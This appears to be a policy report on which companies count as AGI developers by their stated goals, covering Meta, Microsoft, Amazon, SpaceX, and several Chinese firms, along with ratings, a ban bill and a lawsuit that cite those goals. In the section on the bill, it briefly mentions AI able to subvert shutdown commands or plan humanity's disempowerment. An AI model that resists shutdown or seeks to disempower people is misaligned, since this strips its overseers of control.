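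Android Authority's *Meta's next project is open source artificial general intelligence* (2024) noted that when Zuckerberg made his announcement, Meta's chief scientist, Yann LeCun, had recently expressed doubt that AGI would arrive any time soon. LeCun left at the end of 2025 to start his own company. His doubts were about timing, so they do not affect Meta's classification. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI) had faced the reverse situation at Salesforce, where only the chief scientist hoped for AGI. Zuckerberg holds a majority of Meta's shareholder votes, so his statements are unusually good evidence of what the company will do. If he retracted the goal, that would be the clearest way for Meta to stop counting as an AGI company.

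### Microsoft: a superintelligence team under a sceptical chief executive

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, dismissed companies' claims to have reached an AGI milestone as "nonsensical benchmark hacking" in a February 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel. He said that the real benchmark was the world economy growing at 10%. He was criticising a way of measuring progress and could still want to build AGI.

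Microsoft had agreed not to pursue AGI under its partnership with OpenAI, according to Bloomberg Government's *Microsoft to Pursue Superintelligence After OpenAI Deal* (2025), so it could not have declared the goal at the time without contradicting that agreement. The 2023 survey may therefore have counted Microsoft as an AGI lab while the agreement was in force. That result can be reasonable under a conduct test, which is not based on a company's promises or goals.

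The companies lifted the restriction in October 2025. On 6 November, Mustafa Suleyman, head of the Microsoft AI division, announced a new MAI Superintelligence Team. He told Goldman and Kahn (2025) that Microsoft was now "free to pursue our own superintelligence" (*Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for ‘superintelligence’*).

Suleyman's definition of "humanist superintelligence" makes this statement weaker than it sounds. Suleyman (2025) described it as advanced AI that remains "controllable, aligned, and firmly in service to humanity", which covers how the system should behave but barely covers how capable it should be. He also rejected "narratives about a race to AGI" in Microsoft AI's *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* and wrote that the team was not building "an ill-defined and ethereal superintelligence". Goldman and Kahn thought the word was, for now, "better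 marketing than science".

Although Suleyman rejected the race to AGI, his announcement committed the team to building the "most capable systems" that keep humans in control, and Bloomberg Government reported that the team would pursue milestones even more ambitious than AGI. Suleyman's words therefore qualify Microsoft as an AGI company from November 2025 on the equivalent-aim reading, but not on the literal reading, because he mentioned AGI only to distance himself from the race towards it.

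In 2026 Microsoft's statements became less clear. By August Ali Farhadi was leading the team, and he told Foley (2026), in *Microsoft 2.5*, that its long-term mission was self-sufficiency. Microsoft could do this by matching the models it gets from OpenAI, whether or not these reach human level. In October, *Microsoft CEO defends ‘superintelligence’ term, warns of AI security risks* (Quasim, 2026) reported that Nadella called superintelligence "as good a name as anything". He was talking about the US government's new name for AI, so this does not count as a declaration of Microsoft's goal.

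A month later Nadella called himself "AGI-pilled", slang for taking the prospect of AGI very seriously. Slashdot's *Satya Nadella Says He's AGI-Pilled Now* (2026) reproduces the report, in which he limited the label to questions about how AGI might reorganise the economy. He was less dismissive than in 2025, but he was making a forecast about society, not stating a plan for Microsoft.

*Really, really nervous* (Abhijith M B, 2026) reports that Suleyman, also in November 2026, called AI that improves AI a dangerous capability, although Microsoft was still racing to the frontier. None of this cancels the 2025 announcement. But Microsoft would have a good case for leaving the category if the team declared self-sufficiency its only purpose and dropped "superintelligence" from its name.

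### Amazon: a name without a declaration

GCRI searched for an AGI project at Amazon in 2020 and found none. Since 2023 the company has had a team called "AGI", led until the end of 2025 by Rohit Prasad, previously head scientist for the voice assistant Alexa. Fortune (2025) describes the team as part of a scramble to develop a competitive language model after the launch of ChatGPT, one that could also revive Alexa. A company could plausibly build general-purpose models for these commercial reasons without believing that AGI is near.

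Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, announced Prasad's departure in a December 2025 message to staff that Amazon published. Jassy put Peter DeSantis, a long-serving cloud computing executive, in charge of a new organisation covering AI models, chips and quantum computing, including "the team we've called 'AGI'". Later in the message Jassy used AGI as the organisation's name, although the words "we've called" and the quotation marks suggest some distance from it. He credited the organisation with twelve foundation models, used by tens of thousands of companies, and said he looked forward to "meaningful capabilities for our customers". He did not define AGI or say that Amazon would build it.

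Amazon has long said that it wants to be Earth's most customer-centric company, which is compatible with almost any technical goal, so the only evidence that it aims for AGI is the name of a team. That resembles the "AGI" tags on small software projects, which GCRI set aside as claims without activity. Unlike those projects, Amazon's team has trained general-purpose models, and a leading researcher, Pieter Abbeel, runs its most advanced work. Abbeel co-founded Covariant, the robotics company that GCRI left out of its 2020 list for lack of information.

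It is reasonable to count Amazon as an AGI company from 2023, because companies do not usually name a research organisation after something they do not intend to make. Amazon is still the weakest of these five cases, and anyone applying the criterion strictly would wait until the company stated the aim. It could also rename the team without changing its models, so a new name should remove Amazon from the category only if the work changes too.

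### SpaceX: a goal whose owner is disappearing

When Musk introduced xAI in July 2023, he said its goal was to "build a good AGI" with the purpose of trying to understand the universe. Aguirre quotes the statement, which meets the criterion on the literal reading. SpaceX, Musk's rocket and satellite company, bought xAI in February 2026.

SpaceX confirmed in its May 2026 IPO filing that it planned to absorb xAI fully. TechRepublic's *Historic SpaceX IPO Filing Reveals Starlink, AI, and Mars Ambitions* quotes a sentence from the filing that describes AI as speeding up SpaceX's mission to settle other planets, learn "the true nature of the universe" and spread consciousness to the stars. The sentence keeps xAI's purpose of understanding the universe but doesn't mention the good AGI that was supposed to achieve it. On its own, it shows that SpaceX wants to use AI, but not that it aims to build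 AGI.

As long as xAI remains a separate subsidiary, it is the legal entity that holds the goal. Once SpaceX absorbs it, that entity will no longer exist. In a merger, the surviving company normally takes over the other's debts and contracts, but a declared goal is neither. Unless a rule covers this case, an organisation could lose its status as an AGI company through a merger alone, even if the same staff kept training the same models in the same data centres.

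Leaders of several AI companies, including Elon Musk, signed a "White House Accord on Super Intelligence" in September 2026, but reports name different companies as the one he leads. Lawler lists xAI among the companies whose leaders signed and calls Musk its chief executive, whereas TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) calls him the chief executive of SpaceX. By then the combined business also used the name SpaceXAI. In October, after a follower on X asked whether he would adopt the president's preferred term, Musk reportedly said he would change the name to SpaceXSI (*Free Press Journal*, *Elon Musk, Jensen Huang & Other Trump Allies Adopt 'Super Intelligence'* (2026)). A name changed to match the president's preferred term is not evidence that the company aims to build superintelligence.

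SpaceX's finances are clearer evidence of its commitment to AI than its names are. The unit that contains xAI and the social network X earned only $818 million in revenue in the first quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *SpaceX not the behemoth everyone thought* (2026). But SpaceX reportedly directed about $20 billion toward AI in 2025, more than its revenue of $18.67 billion that year (TechRepublic). In its pitch to investors, AI accounts for 93% of the market that SpaceX hopes to serve (Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Joins Battle for Control of $26.5 Trillion AI Market* (2026)). A company that spends this much on AI cannot plausibly claim that xAI's goal is not its own. SpaceX should count as an AGI company from February 2026, and should stop counting if it sells the AI business or publicly gives up the goal.

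### When each company entered, and how it could leave

The table gives the most defensible date for each company. Every date except Meta's depends on treating one unit's statements or name as evidence about the whole company.

| Company | Entry | On whose words | What would count as leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | 2014, when Google bought DeepMind | Hassabis and DeepMind | Selling DeepMind, or DeepMind giving up the goal |
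| Meta | January 2024 | Zuckerberg | A retraction by Zuckerberg or a successor |
| Microsoft | November 2025, on the equivalent-aim reading | Suleyman | Replacing superintelligence with a goal such as self-sufficiency |
| Amazon | 2023, on weak evidence | Nobody's; the team's name implies the goal | Renaming the team and changing its work |
| SpaceX | February 2026 (xAI from July 2023) | Musk, speaking for xAI | Selling the AI business, or publicly giving up the goal |

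In 2023 Schuett thought that companies like Meta and Microsoft might become more focused on AGI over time, and both declared an AGI goal within three years. A list compiled only once, in the year of the survey, would have missed them unless it also included companies based on their conduct.

### Whose words should count

One possible rule is to classify only the unit that stated the goal. This works well for research, because a study of DeepMind's safety practices does not need to cover Google's advertising business. It works badly for regulation, because a unit may not be a legal person and may not control its own budget, chips or product releases. Amazon's AGI team, for example, could not comply with a duty to set up a board risk committee, because it has no board. The rule also lets a parent company avoid a duty by moving researchers into a unit that has never said anything about AGI,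 and it would no longer cover xAI once SpaceX has absorbed it.

Classifying a parent company as an AGI company whenever any of its units has stated the goal would close these gaps, but it would include too many companies. Maluuba, the Canadian company that wanted to "solve" AGI, would have made Microsoft an AGI company as soon as Microsoft bought it, years before Microsoft announced the goal itself. If a large bank bought Alder, the hypothetical scheduling-app company with eight employees, the bank would become an AGI company too, and its customers and regulators would learn nothing useful from the label.

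A third option is to rely on what the executive who controls the company says. This gives a clear answer for Meta, where Zuckerberg stated the goal and holds voting control. It works less well for Alphabet. Hassabis speaks for DeepMind but does not run Alphabet. Pichai runs Alphabet, but he writes to shareholders about helpful AI. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold voting control. The New York Times reported in February 2025 that Brin had told staff in a memo that the final race to AGI was under way, but a leaked memo is a poor basis for a legal classification.

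Microsoft has no controlling shareholder, so the rule would presumably be based on the remarks of Nadella, which are inconsistent, and not those of Suleyman, who announced the goal. Musk runs several companies, so a rule based on the person could apply the 2023 statement he made on behalf of xAI to the carmaker Tesla as well. His companies' names can also change because of an exchange on social media, so his casual remarks are an unstable basis for anything meant to last.

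A narrower version of the parent rule would avoid the worst of these results. A unit's goal would count as the parent's if the parent had publicly endorsed it, or if the unit developed the parent's main general-purpose models. Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon and SpaceX would then qualify through their AI units' stated goals, while Meta would qualify directly. Microsoft would not have qualified through Maluuba, and the bank that bought Alder would not have qualified unless it had adopted Alder's mission. However, somebody would have to judge from a company's conduct which models are its main ones, which can be difficult when a company like Microsoft sells its own models alongside OpenAI's.

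## DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu: stated goals in Chinese

Aguirre's list of companies that intend to develop AGI includes three from China. DeepSeek is a privately held developer in Hangzhou, Alibaba is an e-commerce and cloud computing group, and Zhipu is a Beijing company that grew out of a research group at Tsinghua University. All three have stated this goal more plainly than Microsoft or Amazon. But foreigners often read their statements in translation, and the Chinese term for AGI has a second, much weaker meaning. Many of those readers live in countries with no authority over the companies.

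### DeepSeek: an English acronym in a Chinese sentence

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told an interviewer in 2024, "Our destination is AGI." The newsletter High Capacity gives both the translation and the original Chinese, in which Liang used the English acronym, so the term didn't need translating. The remark meets the criterion on the literal reading. Liang controls the company, so his statements are good evidence of its aims, as Zuckerberg's are for Meta.

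Others who classify DeepSeek rely on different evidence. Aguirre cites its goal to "explore the essence of AGI", which could also describe a purely academic project, and a GitHub post about "our shared AGI goals". METR cites the company's profile on Hugging Face, a model-sharing website. DeepSeek does not publish annual reports, so anyone applying the criterion has to work from interviews and web pages like these.

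### Alibaba: from no sign of AGI to superintelligence

Fitzgerald and colleagues found no AGI project at Alibaba in 2020. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, told investors on an earnings call in February 2025 that pursuing AGI was the company's primary aim in AI. Alibaba therefore counts as an AGI company from that month at the latest. The 2020 search was mainly in English, so it could have missed a statement in Chinese.

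Aguirre relies on a weaker statement of confidence that better models and more reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) "will propel us closer to achieving AGI". This is a forecast, although it treats AGI as worth reaching. Wu went further in September 2025. According to Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, he described AGI as a certainty and artificial superintelligence as the ultimate goal. He was speaking at Alibaba's annual technology conference, so it is fair to treat the goal as the company's.

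Alibaba released its first Qwen language model in April 2023, almost two years before that earnings call. Alibaba would have counted as an AGI company sooner under a conduct test than under the stated-goal criterion, as would Meta.

### Zhipu and MiniMax: goals in stock exchange documents

Zhipu sold shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. As with US filings, false statements in a Hong Kong prospectus can have legal consequences, including for directors. Zhipu told investors that it began in 2019 with the idea of pursuing AGI in China. Linklaters (2026), the law firm that advised Zhipu on the sale, called AGI the company's "ultimate goal".

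Zhipu has kept repeating this goal as its name has changed. Its *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended 31 December 2025*, issued under its formal English name at the time, Knowledge Atlas Technology, gives its sole objective as "enabling machines to think like humans" and describes the company as "driven by the faith in AGI". By August 2026 the company was called Z.AI. Its *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* defines AGI as "the sum total of human intelligence" and says such a system should eventually be able to produce original knowledge on a par with the theory of relativity. This is closer to superintelligence than to most definitions of AGI, so Z.AI could build a system that matched an ordinary adult at every cognitive task and still be far from its goal.

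Legal responsibility adds limited weight to these statements, because it is very hard to prove that a distant ambition is false. A spending commitment is easier to check. Yicai Global's *Zhipu AI Soars in Hong Kong Stock Market Debut* reports that Zhipu committed about 70% of the net proceeds to research on "general-purpose artificial intelligence models". Any developer of large language models could make that commitment, whether or not it wanted to build AGI. According to its accounts, Z.AI spent 2.13 billion yuan on research and development in the first half of 2026, more than twice its revenue, so its stated goal is not one of the claims without activity that the 2020 survey set aside.

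MiniMax, another Chinese developer that listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, does not use the term AGI in the overview of its draft listing document, but commits itself there to "driving AI innovation towards performing the full range of human intellectual tasks". That is nearly a textbook definition of AGI, so MiniMax passes on the equivalent-aim reading. It also passes on the literal reading if a company profile reproduced by Caproasia is counted, since MiniMax calls itself an "Artificial General Intelligence technology company" there, but it does not pass on the more formal listing document alone.

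### One Chinese term with two meanings

The usual Chinese term for AGI is 通用人工智能, literally "general artificial intelligence". William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang, analysts at CSET, told Kuo in *Chinese Artificial General Intelligence* that the researcher Pei Wang proposed it for the same concept that his colleague Ben Goertzel was calling AGI. Goertzel later said he preferred Wang's word order but kept "AGI" because he thought people might misconstrue "GAI".

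通用人工智能, the Chinese term for AGI, can also mean "general-purpose AI", which need not come anywhere near human ability. On the day Zhipu listed, the Hong Kong technology park Cyberport announced that Zhipu was the first listed company with 通用人工智能 foundation models as its core business (*數碼港企業智譜港交所上市* (2026)). TechNode's *Zhipu AI becomes the world's first public company centered on AGI foundation* (2026) made the same claim in English about "AGI foundation models". Beijing Daily's *'Global LLM First–Mover' Goes to Beijing* (2026), on the Beijing city government's English website, instead used "general-purpose artificial intelligence foundation models". Yicai Global used both translations in one article.

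The government's plans contain the same ambiguity. China's five-year plan for 2026–2030, published in March 2026, includes the phrase 探索通用人工智能发展路径, an instruction to officials to explore development paths for 通用人工智能. The table shows how much the meaning depends on the translation.

| Text | If the term means AGI | If it means general-purpose AI |
|---|---|---|
| Claim about Zhipu's core business | Zhipu builds models intended to lead to human-level AI, which supports counting it as an AGI company | Zhipu builds models that can do many kinds of task, as Mistral and Cohere do, which is not enough |
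| Five-year plan | The state wants to find a route to human-level AI | The state wants to make AI more versatile, which continues its existing industrial policy |

For Zhipu, the ambiguity affects one sentence but not the overall result, because the company has defined AGI and named it as a goal in English. The ambiguity matters more for the five-year plan, which uses the phrase without defining it.

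Specialists disagree about which meaning is more common. According to a translator's note in CSET's English version of *Song-Chun Zhu*, an interview by Yuan (2025), Chinese writers usually use the term to mean a broadly capable form of AI rather than one that resembles human cognition. Hannas and Chang, who also work at CSET, take the opposite view. Their team studied thousands of Chinese documents and found that writers used the Chinese and English terms interchangeably, often putting "AGI" in brackets after the Chinese.

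The interview itself fits the translator's note poorly. Zhu, who heads Peking University's Institute for Artificial Intelligence, told Yuan that general AI must be able to complete unlimited tasks, find tasks for itself and act on its own values. He had also designed a test for it, inspired by developmental tests for human infants. His description sounds much more like AGI than like a versatile chatbot.

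The acronym in brackets can also mislead. *国内领先人工智能企业，多元大模型矩阵深筑护城河* (2026), a report on Zhipu by the Chinese broker 中信建投证券, puts "AGI" after 通用大模型, which means "general-purpose large models". It seems to attach the acronym to an ordinary product category. A definition or a description of the intended abilities is better evidence than either term, which is a good reason to use the equivalent-aim reading for statements in Chinese.

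Trivium China's *What China's 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance* calls the plan's reference to AGI the first explicit one in a major national policy document, but takes the cautious verb "explore" as a sign that Beijing is not convinced current methods will achieve AGI. Euclera's English translation, *15th Five-Year Plan*, has "exploring pathways towards general AI", which makes general AI sound a little more like a goal. GovAI's *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing* notes that the term had already appeared in the official summary of an April 2023 meeting of the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making group, and translates it as "general artificial intelligence systems".

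In the forum discussion *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, one participant called the phrase "genuinely ambiguous". Another argued that it still mattered, because five-year plans usually influence the promotion criteria for provincial leaders and so direct state resources. However, less than half a sentence of the roughly 140-page plan is about the subject.

### Whether the companies' goals are also the state's

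Some analysts use the companies' goals as evidence about China as a whole. CSET's *Wuhan's AI Development* treats it as confirmed that the United States and China are racing to build AGI. It says that DeepSeek aims to build AGI and that other Chinese companies, research institutes and the national government share this goal. The Jamestown Foundation argues that AGI is central to Beijing's strategy, pointing out that local governments have run initiatives under the name 通用人工智能 since 2020. That evidence also depends on translating the term as "AGI".

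The Wire China's *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* (2025) argues that China's top leaders had not made AGI a national target and that most of the government's influential advisers doubt it is imminent. The five-year plan, which appeared six months later, slightly weakens the claim about a national target, if its phrase means AGI at all.

The two sides can draw opposite conclusions from similar material. The Jamestown Foundation cites Xi Jinping's April 2025 call to the Politburo to "seize the decisive opportunity" in AI. Helen Toner, another CSET analyst, noted in DigiChina's *Forum* on that month's Politburo session that the official summary mentioned neither AGI nor superintelligence. Toner's observation is more useful here, because a government can want to lead in AI without aiming for human-level systems.

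ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question*, a staged debate between a believer and a sceptic, separates three issues: whether policymakers are committed to AGI, whether the leading laboratories think it is feasible and near, and whether investors are paying for it. A founder's stated goal is direct evidence only about the founder's own company. High Capacity finds that many Chinese technology leaders talk openly and often about pursuing AGI, while officials talk about computing infrastructure, data, models and applications.

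Chinese companies that use the term AGI may not attach the same expectations to it as companies in California do. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* says that Chinese developers talk less about AGI as a turning point in human history, though it names Liang and Wu as exceptions. Z.AI's interim results fit the general pattern. They describe stages from chat to coding and eventually to AI that works without supervision, and they estimate the market at several of these stages. The company states AGI as its goal but expects to earn money long before AGI arrives.

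The companies may also make these statements partly to attract recruits and investors. Zhipu's chief executive, Zhang Peng, said in a podcast interview that the company's original goal was to explore what AGI ultimately is, not simply to make money. That goal might appeal to researchers with several job offers. It could still be sincere, and spending more than twice its revenue on research suggests that Zhipu is serious about building better models, though it doesn't show how capable the company expects them to become.

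### What the criterion is worth to a foreign government

The US and UK governments cannot require DeepSeek to appoint a chief risk officer or commission an audit, and they cannot easily ask the company what an ambiguous sentence meant. They can use the stated-goal criterion mainly to decide which companies to examine.

Monitoring is probably the best use of the stated-goal criterion. According to CSET's report on Wuhan, the United States and its allies lack a reliable system for tracking China's progress in AI. Liang named AGI as DeepSeek's goal in 2024, so an analyst who followed such statements could have been watching the company before its R1 model made it famous abroad in January 2025. Campaigners and researchers do something similar when they include Chinese developers in lists and safety ratings. A mistaken entry on a monitoring list does little harm unless officials treat the list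 of company ambitions as proof of a national programme and speed up their own in response.

The criterion is less useful in export policy. The US Commerce Department restricted exports to Zhipu in January 2025, citing the company's contribution to China's military modernisation rather than its pursuit of AGI. Controls on advanced chips depend mainly on the chip's performance and destination. A rule based on stated goals would be easy to avoid, since a Chinese company could use the word AGI at home and tell foreigners that it makes general-purpose models, and the same Chinese sentence could defensibly be translated either way.

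Stated goals can help to identify which companies an international agreement on AGI would need to cover. Zhipu has already joined the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments of May 2024, which did not require it to declare any such goal. But negotiators who wrote "AGI" into a binding text would have to agree on what the Chinese term, 通用人工智能, meant. Without a definition, one side could believe it had agreed to limit human-level AI, while the other could be accused of breaking the agreement with an ordinary language model. It would be safer for the text to describe the abilities in question in both languages.

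## Campaigns, ratings, a bill and a lawsuit that cite the companies' goals

Foreign governments can do little with DeepSeek's stated goal except watch the company. In the United States, campaigners, two members of Congress and four nonprofit groups have cited such goals to try to slow or stop AI development. They may use a stated goal to choose targets, which exempts companies without that goal, as evidence, for instance that a company means to take a particular risk, or only to make a document more persuasive. They seldom say which use they intend, and they use the goals to choose targets much less often than talk of "AGI companies" would suggest.

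### Aguirre's case for preventing AGI

Aguirre (2025) argued in *Keep the Future Human* that governments should prevent the development of AGI and superintelligence and encourage more limited AI tools instead. He is a physicist and leads the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. He describes AI at least as good as humans at nearly all tasks as "the stated goal of many major AI companies". He adds in a footnote that DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were founded specifically to develop AGI, and that Meta, Microsoft and others are now doing much the same.

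Unlike this footnote, the table of eight AGI companies on the essay's website leaves out Microsoft. The table lists all eight as having explicitly stated that they intend to develop AGI, but Aguirre concedes in the Anthropic entry that Dario Amodei "did not explicitly say that he wants to build it". The Zhipu entry relies on a newspaper's report that the company was developing video-generation technology as a pathway to AGI, which is weaker evidence than Zhipu's later statements to investors. The table also omits Safe Superintelligence (SSI), although its founders had named it after its goal in June 2024.

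Aguirre's proposals do not use the table to decide whom to regulate, so these gaps do not affect them. He wants developers to report the computing power they use to train and run AI models, and governments to set hard caps on it. He thinks the caps are enforceable because only a handful of companies control the supply of specialised chips. He also wants strict liability for systems that combine high autonomy, broad generality and superior intelligence, so that their developers would pay for harm even if nobody proved carelessness. The most dangerous systems would need extensive safety guarantees before anyone developed or deployed them. These rules could apply to Mistral, even though its chief executive does not believe in AGI, but they would not affect Alder, the invented scheduling-app company whose mission is to build AGI.

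In the essay, Aguirre uses the companies' statements to support two claims. The first is that companies are trying to build the systems he wants to prevent, so he is asking governments to ban something that is actually being pursued. The second is that AGI is likely to arrive soon. One of his reasons is that the companies, which have information the public lacks, believe they can build it within a few years. The statements support the first claim much better than the second, because a company knows its own aims but has an interest in persuading investors that it will succeed.

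Even as statements of intention, the companies' goals do not exactly match Aguirre's concern. He defines "full" AGI as a system that performs essentially all human cognitive tasks at or above the level of top experts, a much higher standard than matching an ordinary adult. A company could say it aims to build AGI in the usual sense without aiming for the system he most wants to stop. He could fairly reply that no company has promised to stop at the lower level.

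### The Statement on Superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a much shorter appeal, the Statement on Superintelligence. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that would significantly outperform all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. The prohibition would last until there is broad scientific consensus that superintelligence can be developed safely and controllably, and strong public support. The reason given is that many leading AI companies have the stated goal of building superintelligence in the coming decade. The signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of deep learning.

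The introduction names no companies, and the prohibition would apply to everyone, including a government laboratory that had never announced a goal. The stated goal is a premise of the argument because it helps explain why anyone should prohibit a technology that does not exist.

The premise was reasonably accurate when the Statement appeared. SSI's only purpose was to build superintelligence, and the chief executives of Meta, Alibaba and OpenAI had all named it as an aim. However, not all the companies meant the same thing by the term as the signatories did. Mark Zuckerberg did not say that Meta's "personal superintelligence" would outperform all humans at essentially everything. The reference to the coming decade also mixes the companies' aims with their forecasts.

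### How the AI Safety Index chooses and grades companies

The Future of Life Institute also publishes a report card twice a year. The July edition, the *AI Safety Index* (2026), grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains. Seven outside experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, assigned the grades using public documents and answers to a survey, which only five of the nine companies completed.

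The Index mainly covers companies that have released the most capable models, or that did so earlier and still invest in new ones. The institute consulted Arena, a public leaderboard, in April 2026, and required at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia. A company does not need to have declared any goal, though DeepSeek is a partial exception. It had no model near the top of the leaderboard then, but the institute kept it for one more edition because of its "sustained investment toward superintelligence-level research". This reason concerns what DeepSeek does, but it would be hard to recognise research as "superintelligence-level" without knowing what the company hopes to build.

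This method produced the same eight companies as Aguirre's table, plus Mistral. The match is weaker confirmation than it looks, because Aguirre drew partly on companies' answers to the institute's 2024 survey, which favoured companies already in the Index. It still suggests that nearly all the developers of leading released models had by then declared an aim to build AGI or something close to it. So the choice between a stated goal and a capability test matters mostly for companies such as Mistral, which has leading models but hasn't declared that aim, and SSI, which has declared it but hasn't released a model.

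The table gives each company's overall grade and its grade for existential safety, the domain covering extreme risks from future systems that could match or exceed human abilities.

| Company | Overall grade | Score (maximum 4.3) | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | D |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | F |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | D− | 0.88 | F |
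| Alibaba Cloud | D− | 0.87 | F |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | F |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F |

The report gives OpenAI an overall grade of C+ in one line but a C in its grade tables. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) also lists the grade as a C.

Companies' goals matter most in the existential safety domain. One of its four indicators is whether "companies developing AGI" have published credible and detailed strategies for avoiding catastrophe. This is a sensible use of a stated goal. If a company says it will build a system more capable than people, it is fair to ask how it plans to control that system, and hard for the company to dismiss the question. Z.ai is the clearest example of a gap between goal and plan. It aims to build a machine equal to "the sum total of human intelligence", yet the Index found it had published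 no safety framework and left existential safety to government guidance, which a reviewer called "complete passivity".

None of the companies had a satisfactory answer. Reviewers found that even Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had "no explicit safety strategy", and that they scored above the rest only because of their research and their support for outside researchers. The previous edition had reached a similar result. According to Tech Brew's *AI labs score poor marks in safety group’s latest report card* (2025), the institute said that no company had a plan for safe superintelligence. The other three indicators cover monitoring, technical research and help for outsiders, so a company with a D+ may have a good research record but no plan for AGI. The overall score averages six domains, so this one accounts for only a sixth of it.

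Mistral's F in this domain is harder to justify by its goals, because it has not declared an aim to build AGI. The reviewers complain that its leaders "consistently" play down frontier risk and offer no strategy for controlling advanced systems. That may justify a low grade, but only because of what Mistral's models can do or may soon do. Grading Mistral on an indicator written for "companies developing AGI" assumes that it is one, which Arthur Mensch disputes.

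The Index also overlaps with the institute's campaigning. One of its ten indicators on information sharing is whether a company has endorsed the Statement on Superintelligence, so a company can gain credit for supporting a prohibition that the institute promotes. A company whose goal is superintelligence could gain that credit only by supporting a prohibition on its own goal. Readers who care about safety practices but oppose the prohibition have reason to discount this indicator, though it has little effect on the overall grades.

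The Index also reports that reassuring public messages from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI diverged from their conduct, which made their stated commitments "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice". Stated goals deserve somewhat more trust than stated safety commitments, because outsiders can see the companies spending enormous sums on more capable models. However, spending alone does not prove that they want AGI.

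### The bill to ban superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026. The bill, which has not become law, would permanently ban the development and deployment of superintelligence and pause all advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had set safety rules and a process for reviewing models.

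*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, counts a system as artificial superintelligence if its cognitive abilities equal or surpass those of humans across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or if it could easily be modified to reach that level. A system also qualifies if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, for example by overthrowing the US government. The penalties are up to 20 years in prison for individuals and the "corporate death penalty" for companies, a phrase that usually means forced dissolution. A new cabinet-level agency would enforce the ban, remove dangerous capabilities from other systems, and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence.

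The ban applies to any "person or entity", whatever its stated aim. Mistral would break the law by building a qualifying system even if it denied that AGI was possible. Alder could keep promising AGI as long as it didn't build such a system.

Critics object that the definition covers far more than superintelligence. Reason, a libertarian magazine, argued in November 2026 that the bill would criminalise today's AI. The objection that the definition is broader than superintelligence is clearly right about the summary. Matching human performance is enough for AGI but not for superintelligence as usually defined, so the bill would ban AGI while calling it superintelligence.

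Given its wording, the bill could quite plausibly ban existing systems too, though this is less certain. "A broad range" of tasks need not include nearly all of them. Aguilera Briones found that systems from 2024 and 2025 already counted as AGI under definitions based on task performance, and Greg Brockman believes that OpenAI reached AGI with GPT-6 Astra. If a court agreed with him, OpenAI would have to hand Astra over to an agency responsible for destroying it. The phrase about easy modification widens the definition further, because it could include a weaker model that would reach human level if connected to better software tools.

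The sponsors have not described the threshold consistently. The press release for the bill, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, refers to systems that "surpass" human intelligence, while the summary refers to systems that match it. The press release also counts systems with dangerous abilities, such as subverting shutdown commands, among those banned. Under the summary, the agency would remove that ability from a system, which suggests that the system itself could be kept.

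A supporter could defend a low threshold as a safety margin, since a system that far exceeded human abilities might be impossible to stop. That argument is serious, but it supports a ban on AGI, and the sponsors would do better to argue for one openly. The part of the definition about disempowering humanity is much closer to what they fear. It also follows Schuett's advice to define particular dangerous capabilities rather than general intelligence, although testing such a capability safely would be difficult. According to Reason, Casar has since named a narrower measure, a ban on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress.

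According to the press release, the bill "holds these frontier labs to their words". Those words are promises about safety rather than AGI. Meta had said it would "stop development", and OpenAI that it would "halt further development", if their technology became more than they could operate safely. Anthropic had promised in 2023 to pause training or delay deployment if its models outpaced its safeguards. The AI Safety Index supports the charge that such promises were unreliable. It found that all three companies and Google DeepMind had weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally.

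Still, the bill goes well beyond what the companies promised. Their pledges applied only if a danger arose that their safeguards could not handle, and each company would have judged for itself whether that had happened. Sanders and Casar propose a permanent ban on one kind of system and a pause that begins without any finding about a particular model. They may be right that this is necessary, but citing the pledges is rhetoric, because the rule would work the same way if the companies had promised nothing.

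If the bill passed, an executive who announced that AGI had arrived would be handing prosecutors evidence that the company had built something illegal.

### The lawsuit against five developers

On 12 November 2026, four nonprofit groups asked a California court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX from building more capable AI. The plaintiffs are the consumer group Public Citizen, the Heat Initiative, the Alliance for Secure AI and the Irreplaceable Education Fund. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) calls the defendants the "Frontier AI Companies" and describes frontier systems as those "at the leading edge of AI capability".

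The label refers to what the companies' models can do, and it fits the list of defendants better than the stated-goal criterion does. The table compares that list with the two lists connected to the Future of Life Institute.

| Company | Aguirre's table | AI Safety Index, July 2026 | Lawsuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI or SpaceX | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Alibaba, DeepSeek, Zhipu | Yes | Yes | No |
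| Mistral | No | Yes | No |
| Amazon, Microsoft, SSI | No | No | No |

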